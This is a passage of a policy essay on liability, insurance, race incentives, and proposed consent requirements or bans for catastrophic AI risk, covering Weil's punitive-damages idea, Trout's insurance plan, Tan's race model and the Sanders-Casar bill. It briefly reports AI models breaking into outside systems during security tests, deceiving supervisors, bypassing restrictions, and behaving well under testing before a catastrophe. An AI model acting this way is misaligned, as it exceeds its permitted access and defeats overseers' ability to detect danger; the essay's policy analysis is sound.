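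The U.S. Constitution is a harder obstacle, because state courts and legislatures cannot change it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. An award of nine times $100 million would be $900 million. With a one-in-1,000 chance of having to pay that, the company would expect to pay $900,000 for a risk worth $10 million. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, who would include nearly everyone harmed by an AI catastrophe. Weil notes that some precedents support very high multiples. The Wisconsin trespass case *Jacque* is one, but the punitive award there was only $100,000, far less than the $10 billion needed to match the AI risk.

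The company must also be able to pay. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many smaller developers would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more money, if the disaster did not scare off investors. AI companies' finances change quickly, so this list will soon be out of date, but a rule that relies on huge awards will still work better against rich companies than against new ones.

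Juries would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil thinks they can do this with the help of experts, and that their mistakes will do little harm as long as their awards are right on average. The second claim holds only if the company can pay any award. Suppose a company has $12 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $2 billion or $18 billion. The average award is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay only $7 billion, because it cannot pay more than $12 billion.

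### Preventing only the small accidents

Even a company that could pay punitive damages can avoid them without making a catastrophe less likely. In the example, the company expects to pay about $10.1 million, and almost all of this depends on the smaller accident. Suppose a filter would prevent that accident but not the catastrophe. The filter is worth only $100,000 to society, but the company would be willing to pay $5 million for it. It would then have almost no financial reason to guard against the catastrophe.

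Weil recognises this problem, so he would set the highest punitive damages for accidents that companies could best prevent by measures that also make a catastrophe less likely. The clinical trial is a good candidate, unlike a model's bad advice about a drug dose, because a company that stopped its systems from deceiving their supervisors would probably reduce the risk of both such accidents and a catastrophe. Courts would have to tell these cases apart, and the science that would help them is at an early stage.

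*Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) finds the same weakness in an economic model of products such as self-driving cars, which can cause ordinary accidents and may also carry an extreme risk too large for full liability. In the model, making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can help, because it discourages them from giving the AI too much autonomy. If research makes the AI safer in general, a well-designed liability rule can lead companies to do the right amount of it. But if research can target the extreme risk separately, liability cannot produce a fully efficient result. A later version by Chen and co-authors adds that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better.

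Weil also concedes that his proposal works badly if small accidents rarely precede large ones. The rarer the small accidents, the larger each award must be. In the example, a company worth $50 billion could pay the full award only if the smaller accident had at least a one-in-5,000 chance of happening. If that accident were as rare as the catastrophe, the award would have to be $10 trillion.

Recent events suggest that small accidents will not be rare. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, and judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly. The owner of a breached system may have to pay for an investigation and repairs, and any large developer could easily reimburse those costs.

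It is less clear that incidents like these would lead to damages. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, considers a model that repeatedly enters someone's database without destroying data or doing other tangible harm. Tort law gives the owner no remedy, even if she spends a great deal on investigating and protecting herself. Without a successful claim, a court cannot award punitive damages either. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could create a new duty of care based on the federal computer hacking law.

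Anthropic disclosed the incidents itself. If each such report could cost a company $10 billion, the next company would have a strong reason not to investigate or report incidents. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing for AI, because society depends on developers to discover how dangerous their models are. A legislature could impose extra damages on companies that fail to look for harm or report it, but he doubts that such changes would be enough.

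### Should tort law lead or fill the gaps?

Weil was replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, whose *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) argued that tort law should fill the gap until the United States regulated advanced AI, and support regulation after that. They saw advantages in lawsuits because courts can judge each case on its facts when a technology changes too fast for written rules, and because companies find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. Courts also treat a breach of safety rules as strong evidence of negligence, so a company that ignores a regulator risks having to pay damages to its victims as well as a fine.

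But they thought lawsuits would miss too much. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. A case can take years, and most settle before a judge has clarified the law. The threat of damages also does least to deter companies that underestimate the danger. If ten companies assess similar models, the most optimistic one will release its model first, and it has probably made the biggest mistake.

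Weil would use legislation to deal with slow courts and overconfident companies. A statute could announce the liability rules before anyone is hurt, and could require developers to carry insurance, so that a more cautious insurer would also have to accept the risk. His best argument is that a regulator must estimate the danger before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury estimates it after seeing how the system failed. Regulators are also good at enforcing known precautions, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. A company that expects to pay for the danger has a reason to look for new precautions.

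This argument is persuasive for dangers that small accidents reveal. It does not apply to a model that behaves well until it causes a catastrophe, because no jury would see evidence of the danger beforehand. A regulator who required tests before release might find the flaw, though the model could also behave well during the tests.

Ramakrishnan adds that liability can make a company in trouble more reckless. Suppose a developer has $20 billion and expects to lose a lawsuit for $30 billion. If it does nothing, its owners will lose the company. If it rushes out a dangerous model, it has a one-in-ten chance of earning $50 billion, which would let it pay the claim and keep $40 billion. Any further harm the model does costs the owners nothing, since they were about to lose the company anyway.

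He and Weil also disagree about strict liability. Suppose that publishing a model which finds flaws in software would help criminals do $50 million of harm and give everyone else $200 million of benefits, of which the developer would earn $30 million. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $20 million by publishing, so it would not publish. Under a negligence rule, a court could decide that publication was reasonable and that the developer owed nothing. Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit other people. This would work if officials could identify those benefits before publication, when they would know least about them.

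### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when electricity companies would not build nuclear power stations without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance and capped their liability for an accident at $560 million. Private insurers covered the first $60 million, and the government promised the other $500 million. The act also channelled the cost of claims to the plant's operator, so that victims did not have to work out which supplier made the faulty part.

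Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool. Each site now carries about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all American reactors must contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider further help if that is not enough. After a $100 billion accident, the industry and its insurers would pay about $16 billion, while taxpayers or the victims would bear the other $84 billion.

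Residents near two planned power stations challenged the cap, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in 1978. The court considered it a fair exchange because victims would have a guaranteed fund and would not have to prove carelessness. But for harm above the cap, the operator has an almost free right to impose the risk, and residents must rely on Congress.

The scheme gives some evidence that insurers can judge unfamiliar dangers. Private insurers formed a joint organisation, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which inspects reactors and charges more for the riskier ones. Trout cites a 1981 study which calculated from the organisation's premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. A leading government study had estimated once in 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate proved closer to the later accident record. But insurers failed to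 foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001, and many had not realised that their policies would have to cover losses from pandemic lockdowns. They seem better at pricing a danger they have identified than at noticing a new one.

Weil opposes a cap on liability for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear power station safe, so the law on nuclear accidents can concentrate on paying victims, but that nobody can write comparable safety rules for advanced AI. He therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. This difference between nuclear power and AI is important, but even without a cap a developer could pay no more than it owns.

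### Insurers and rivals as supervisors

Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, thinks insurers could help prevent harm as well as pay claims. An insurer can inspect a developer, refuse coverage until it adopts better safeguards, and fund safety research that benefits the whole industry. Developers underinvest in such research because their rivals can copy the results. Developers are also racing for customers, and their founders tend to be optimists. Trout considers these problems more serious than developers' inability to pay damages.

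An insurance requirement would achieve little if it made many companies buy modest coverage for all kinds of AI accidents, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would use their own insurance subsidiaries. Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to insure, for at least $2 billion each, against specified catastrophes such as the failure of critical infrastructure, and would bar them from using their own subsidiaries. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell so much coverage, so the developers would have to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. If the developers failed to agree on one, the state could force insurers to set up a joint organisation like the one for nuclear power.

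Like Price-Anderson, this plan might make one company responsible for each accident and limit what it owes. Trout's earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that this company should usually be the developer, because users can do less to prevent harm the more a model acts on its own and the less they know about how it works. A limit makes insurance cheaper, and Trout expects it to reduce safety only slightly if it is high enough.

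In the earlier example, however, an insurer that covered both risks with a $2 billion policy would expect to pay $100,000 a year for the smaller accident and only $2,000 for the catastrophe, although the catastrophe accounts for 99% of the expected harm. The insurer would therefore make a catastrophe less likely only if the same precautions prevented both. Trout accepts that companies cannot insure against human extinction, and has suggested that the government could charge developers a premium for risks that no private insurer can cover, which would in effect be a tax.

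Another way to raise more money is to make developers share liability. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) proposes that if the company responsible for a catastrophe could not pay all the damages, the other leading companies would pay the rest. Companies doing riskier work would pay a larger share. Many American states already have a similar arrangement, in which insurers help pay claims when another insurer fails.

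Suppose five developers are worth $100 billion each, and one causes $300 billion of harm. At present, the victims would receive at most $100 billion. Under Friedman's plan, the other four developers would pay the remaining $200 billion. For a $10 trillion catastrophe, the five together could pay $500 billion, which is 5% of the harm instead of 1%.

Friedman hopes that developers will watch one another more closely if a rival's mistake could ruin them. Developers have expertise that regulators lack, and could agree on common safety tests or refuse to insure a careless member. But a useful inspection would reveal a company's secrets to its competitors, and companies that meet to discuss safety could also agree to compete less. Friedman would exempt them from antitrust law if necessary. The plan also depends on ordinary liability law working, since developers owe nothing for a rival's mistake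 until a court has held that rival liable.

### When the catastrophe drops out of the decision

A company may ignore even an enormous danger if it believes that a rival will take the same risk anyway. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he revised in 2026, modelled two players racing to deploy AI that can do all human intellectual work. The prize is worth *V*, and deployment costs *I*. The system is safe with probability *π*. If it is not, each player loses *D*, whichever of them deployed it. The player who comes second gets a share *S* of the prize. The expected results are

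first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The term for the catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them, leaving (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*. The player will deploy if this is positive, however bad the catastrophe would be.

For example, suppose the prize for deploying first is $100 billion, deployment costs $10 billion, and the chance that it is safe is 90%. A catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion. The player who deploys first has an expected loss of $20 billion, and the player who comes second has an expected loss of $100 billion. Each player therefore prefers to deploy, although both would be better off if neither did. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, both expected losses would rise by $100 billion, and each player would still prefer to deploy.

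This depends on the assumption that, if the player waits, the rival will deploy with the same chance of disaster. If waiting gave the rival time to make its system safer or persuaded it to wait too, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan cites RAND researchers who studied the decision before a race begins. In their model, both sides can hold back if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the advantage of being first.

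Liability can make the catastrophe count again in a player's decision, because only the player who deploys has to pay. In the example, the player would wait if it would owe more than $800 billion for deploying an unsafe system. Tan calculates that liability should be twice each player's loss, or $2 trillion here, so that the player takes account of the harm to both. He concedes that nobody could pay this, but argues that smaller sums would help.

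Tan would make developers deposit the money before deployment. A developer would lose its deposit if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed. This doesn't quite match his equations, in which the player pays only when the system turns out to be unsafe. Losing the deposit is also a penalty for breaking a safety rule rather than liability for the harm, and it works only if somebody can tell which systems are safe.

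Sharing the prize would also reduce the pressure. If the loser in the example received 45% of it, coming second would be slightly better than going first. Companies might promise in advance, through a "windfall clause", to share extreme profits. Governments would find this harder, since they may be racing for military power. They could not rely on liability either, because an American court cannot make China pay. Weil suggests a treaty under which each country would enforce the other's judgments, but admits that it may not be feasible.

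Tan expects a small disaster to do little by itself to slow the race. It may convince both players that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but the severity of a catastrophe cancels out of the calculation. Weil's punitive damages would have more effect because they fall on one company. Whether $10 billion is enough depends on how much that company thinks it would lose by coming second.

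### The law in late 2026

No American legislature has adopted Weil's proposal. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, as does New York's RAISE Act from January 2027. Both laws leave enforcement to the state. Victims must rely mainly on ordinary tort law. Ramakrishnan describes the first major lawsuits, which include claims that chatbots encouraged people to kill themselves. In one, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager, alleges that OpenAI rushed a model to market over the objections of its safety researchers.

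Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting liability for AI. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue over defective AI systems as they can over other defective products. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about them. Van der Merwe and colleagues had warned that this kind of conditional protection removes a company's reason to do more than the conditions require.

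In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had harmed them, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. A separate directive on defective products explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Victims will not have to prove that the maker was careless. They can recover for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but the directive does not increase their damages to account for a catastrophe that the same defect might have caused but did not.

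## What would it take to require consent to catastrophic AI risk, or to forbid it?

At the end of 2026, an American AI company needs nobody's permission to train a more powerful model. People whom the model injures may be able to sue, but people it only endangers can do little except try to persuade the company to stop. The risk itself falls under rule three, because the company is entitled to impose it. To require consent, a legislature would have to give the people exposed an entitlement to be free from the risk and decide who may waive it for them. To forbid the risk, it would have to make that entitlement inalienable, so that nobody could accept the danger on anyone's behalf.

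### A delay the company chose for itself

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

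Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The company's smaller experiments and its rivals' work can continue while one training run is delayed.

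Anthropic decided when to wait, for how long and what would count as enough security. Amodei writes that the company would stop altogether if it concluded that it could not build AI safely, but it would make that judgment itself too. It can also change its mind, as it did in February 2026 when it dropped its earlier commitments to pause unilaterally. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office lists pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause dangerous work, and accuses the companies of not honouring them.

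Amodei defends voluntary restraint by arguing that good practices spread. He says that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that Anthropic's safety measures drew them there, those companies take more interest in the same measures. This is plausible for measures that are a small burden compared with the talent they attract. Rivals have much less reason to copy a long delay, because it could make them fall behind.

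### What the state laws require

Three American states have passed laws on the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require safety plans and incident reports, with reports due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the start of 2027 and also requires annual independent audits from 2028.

All three leave the decision to train or release a model with the developer. They give the public information that people would need to sensibly accept or refuse a danger, but they give nobody the power to refuse it. New York came closer in 2025, when its legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

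### Eight billion vetoes

Some AI researchers argue that developers wrong people by endangering them without their consent. Stuart Russell has compared AI development to playing Russian roulette with everyone on earth, and Roman Yampolskiy has called it an unethical experiment on human subjects. By Yampolskiy's reasoning, even a unanimous vote would not count as informed consent, because people must know what they are agreeing to, and he thinks nobody can predict or explain what a superintelligent system would do. But ignorance does not by itself make consent impossible. A patient can validly agree to be the first to have a new operation if she knows how little the surgeon knows about it.

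The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends the opposite starting point, which he calls "permissionless innovation". He would let people develop a new technology unless critics can make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. On this view, nobody has a general entitlement to be asked first. Thierer's exception for serious harm might still cover some AI systems, so his disagreement with Russell is partly about who bears the burden of proof.

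Giving everyone alive a veto would amount to a ban. Even if only one person in a million refused, developers would face about 8,000 refusals, and roughly two billion children are too young to consent. Even a system that nearly everyone wanted and that experts had found safe could not go ahead. A workable consent requirement therefore needs a body that can refuse on everyone's behalf.

| Who decides | Who can refuse | On what evidence | How dissenters count | How foreigners count |
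|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Either chamber, by not passing a law | Whatever persuades its members | They can vote members out | They have no vote |
| Licensing agency | The agency's head | The developer's plans and test results | They can lobby or sue | They have no vote |
| Referendum | A majority of voters | The arguments of a public campaign | One vote each | They have no vote |
| Citizens' assembly | Its members, if a law gives them the power | Testimony from experts | Roughly in proportion, if a lottery picks the members | Only if the assembly is international |
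| Treaty | Each government, for its own country | Inspections and shared tests | Through their own government | Through their own government |

### Legislatures and agencies

A bill on data centres shows how legislative consent could work. In March 2026, Sanders, a left-wing senator from Vermont, introduced a bill to pause their construction. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes its text, under which the ban lasts until Congress passes a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium". If Congress failed to agree, developers would therefore have to wait, whereas now they can proceed.

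An agency can assess each system separately, which a legislature can hardly do, but its power depends on what happens after the tests. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would require developers to take part in federal testing before deployment or face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the programme would help Congress judge whether AI might escape human control, and would propose options that include nationalisation. The tests would mainly provide evidence for a later decision. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a newer draft that would let the federal government block deployment. That draft would also override state AI laws, so a lenient federal agency could leave people with less protection than they have now.

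An agency that must give permission before training also needs a test it can apply before the model exists. The 2025 bill covers systems whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials can check the amount of computing in advance, but it measures danger only indirectly. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take a quarter of that in two years and fall below the threshold. A rule based on what a model can do avoids this problem, but officials can apply it with confidence only after the company has trained the model.

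### Referendums, assemblies and treaties

Austria held a national vote in 1978 on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. About 50.5% voted no, and the plant never opened. Voters could refuse this one known source of risk, but they had no vote on the reactors that Czechoslovakia began building in the 1980s at Temelín, near the Austrian border.

Most of the people exposed to catastrophic AI risk, like the Austrians near Temelín, have no vote in the country creating it. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave out nearly everyone at risk. An international assembly could include them. In 2021, a Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world, about one for every 80 million people, discussed climate change. But it had no legal power, and a country leading in AI would have little reason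 to give such a body a veto.

A treaty has a better chance of binding the countries that impose the risk, because their own governments agree to it. But it consists mainly of promises by those countries. Peru could sign a treaty on AI, but could not stop an American company by refusing to sign. If the United States and China agreed on limits, everyone else would gain protection without having had a say, and would lose it if either country withdrew. The two governments have begun with something much smaller, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei mentions the White House has taken steps to set up.

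### A ban with conditions for lifting it

In October 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which demands a prohibition on developing AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes this demand, under which the prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build such AI "safely and controllably", as well as "strong public buy-in".

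The second condition works like a property rule that the public holds collectively, because scientists could not authorise the work over the public's objections. The first condition limits what the public may accept. If 80% of voters were willing to take a 1% risk of disaster in return for a cure for cancer, the ban would remain in place until scientists agreed that the work was safe. Requiring both conditions makes sense because experts have no special authority to decide what risk other people should bear, and voters cannot check the engineering.

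The signatories did not specify what share of scientists counts as a consensus, which country's public must agree, or who decides whether the conditions have been met. AI researchers often work for the companies that want permission, so whether experts agree could depend heavily on which ones are counted.

Polls give only a rough idea of public support. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, published a survey at the same time in which 64% of 2,000 American adults thought developers should either wait for proof that superhuman AI is safe and controllable or never build it. That figure combines people who might eventually consent with people who would always refuse. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed down. Neither result shows what probability of catastrophe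 people would accept, or in return for what. A question about consent would have to state the risk, the likely benefit and what would happen if people refused.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced a bill with a stricter rule. The bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

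*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, comes close to a property rule for advanced AI below superintelligence, with the department holding the right for the public. For superintelligence, it comes close to inalienability. No company could buy permission, and even scientific consensus and public support would not end the ban without a new law from Congress. To deter violations altogether rather than put a price on them, the Act proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

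What a ban on superintelligence covers depends on how it defines the term. Sanders and Casar's summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the first part as covering a system that exceeds human ability. A model that only equalled an ordinary office worker at most tasks could fall under the summary's wording but not Cappelletti's.

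The bill also bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), the text includes six such traits, the first being the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. This closes a gap in rules that apply only to public release, under which a company could keep using a dangerous model to build its successor.

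The current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce the bill again. Democrats will then control both chambers, as EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports, but the moderates among them might not vote for it. President Donald Trump, who could veto the bill, has told the United Nations that he opposes a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

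### Lives that a delay might cost

ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects that a ban would hold back medical breakthroughs, scientific research and productivity. The investor Marc Andreessen went much further in 2023, writing that slowing AI down would lead to deaths and that letting people die in this way was a form of murder. Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs. This is only a partial answer, because the bill might stop the systems most useful to medicine.

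About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent half of these deaths, and a delay puts this off by one year. The delay then results in 30 million deaths, compared with about eight billion if AI killed everyone. If we count only people alive today and treat every life equally, the delay saves more lives than it loses as long as it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points (30 million divided by eight billion). A year's delay might well achieve that if developers spent it on serious safety research, but might not if they merely waited.

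The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette, because everyone alive will otherwise die of something. He concluded that people alive today might benefit from accepting even a high chance of catastrophe. But a surgeon needs each patient's consent, so a hospital may not operate on a whole ward just because the average patient would benefit.

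Bostrom's comparison with surgery shows a difficulty for anyone who relies on consent. A surgeon can treat only the patients who agree, but nobody can build superintelligence only for those who want it. If other people refuse, a dying woman who would gladly take the risk loses her chance of being saved. Those who think killing is worse than failing to save can reply that she has no right to a treatment that might kill her neighbours, but this will not convince people who count only lives saved and lost.

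### Rivals who would carry on

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A three-month pause would use up a quarter to half of that lead.

A rival's recklessness can make the veto of the people exposed useless, but it does not amount to their consent. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and perhaps a pause lasting years, but opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic ban would take effect whether or not any were reached.

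Lifland accepts that the lead is short but draws the opposite conclusion to Amodei's. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so the United States needs an agreement with China. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The plan would usefully test whether a rival would refuse to stop, which people who argue from rivalry usually assume. Its weakness is that American officials might be slow to notice that China was still racing in secret.

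### Disputed odds and a captured veto

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%, but individual answers varied widely. Amodei thinks the probability of disaster isn't fixed, and that developers can make it very small with the right choices. If he is right, the company imposing the risk largely determines its size, and the law has good reason to control the company's choices.

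A person whose right is protected by a property rule can refuse a risk without proving anything. An agency that refuses on her behalf needs a standard, and the result may depend on who bears the burden of proof. If a developer had to show that the chance of catastrophe was below one in a million, no available evidence could satisfy the agency. If the agency had to show that catastrophe was likely, it would almost never refuse.

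Whoever holds the veto may also misuse it. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the Ban Act would give the department's secretary complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure and total authority to define "advanced" AI. A president could appoint a secretary who approved friendly companies' models and refused their competitors'. Large developers might also welcome strict rules that only they could afford to follow.

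Congress could reduce this danger by requiring approval from two independent bodies. Suppose each would wrongly approve a dangerous system 10% of the time and wrongly refuse a safe one 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both approve a dangerous system only 1% of the time, but at least one refuses a safe system 19% of the time. The extra refusals are worth accepting if a catastrophe would be far worse than a delay. The arrangement fails if both bodies rely on the same company's tests or answer to the same president, because their mistakes would no longer be independent.

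### Systems already in use

Reason argues that the Ban Act would outlaw today's leading models. When the sponsors announced it, they said that current models could already automate research to build smarter AI and bypass restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are precursor traits. The ban on systems that can deceive humans could cover even more, including programs that bluff at poker. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so an engineer could not safely assume that the law did not cover familiar products.

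The sponsors may well want to stop some existing models. But if a ban also covers harmless ones, officials would decide which violations to prosecute, and the people an absolute rule is supposed to protect would depend on that discretion.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The Ban Act mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. A definition would have to separate AI that helps researchers from AI that replaces them, even though companies already use models for a growing share of the work. Amodei instead proposes limiting how fast AI improves, as one of five principles for legislation. Officials would then have to measure that speed inside each company. In November 2026, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as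 fast as in an earlier period, but it needed the company's internal data to make the estimate.
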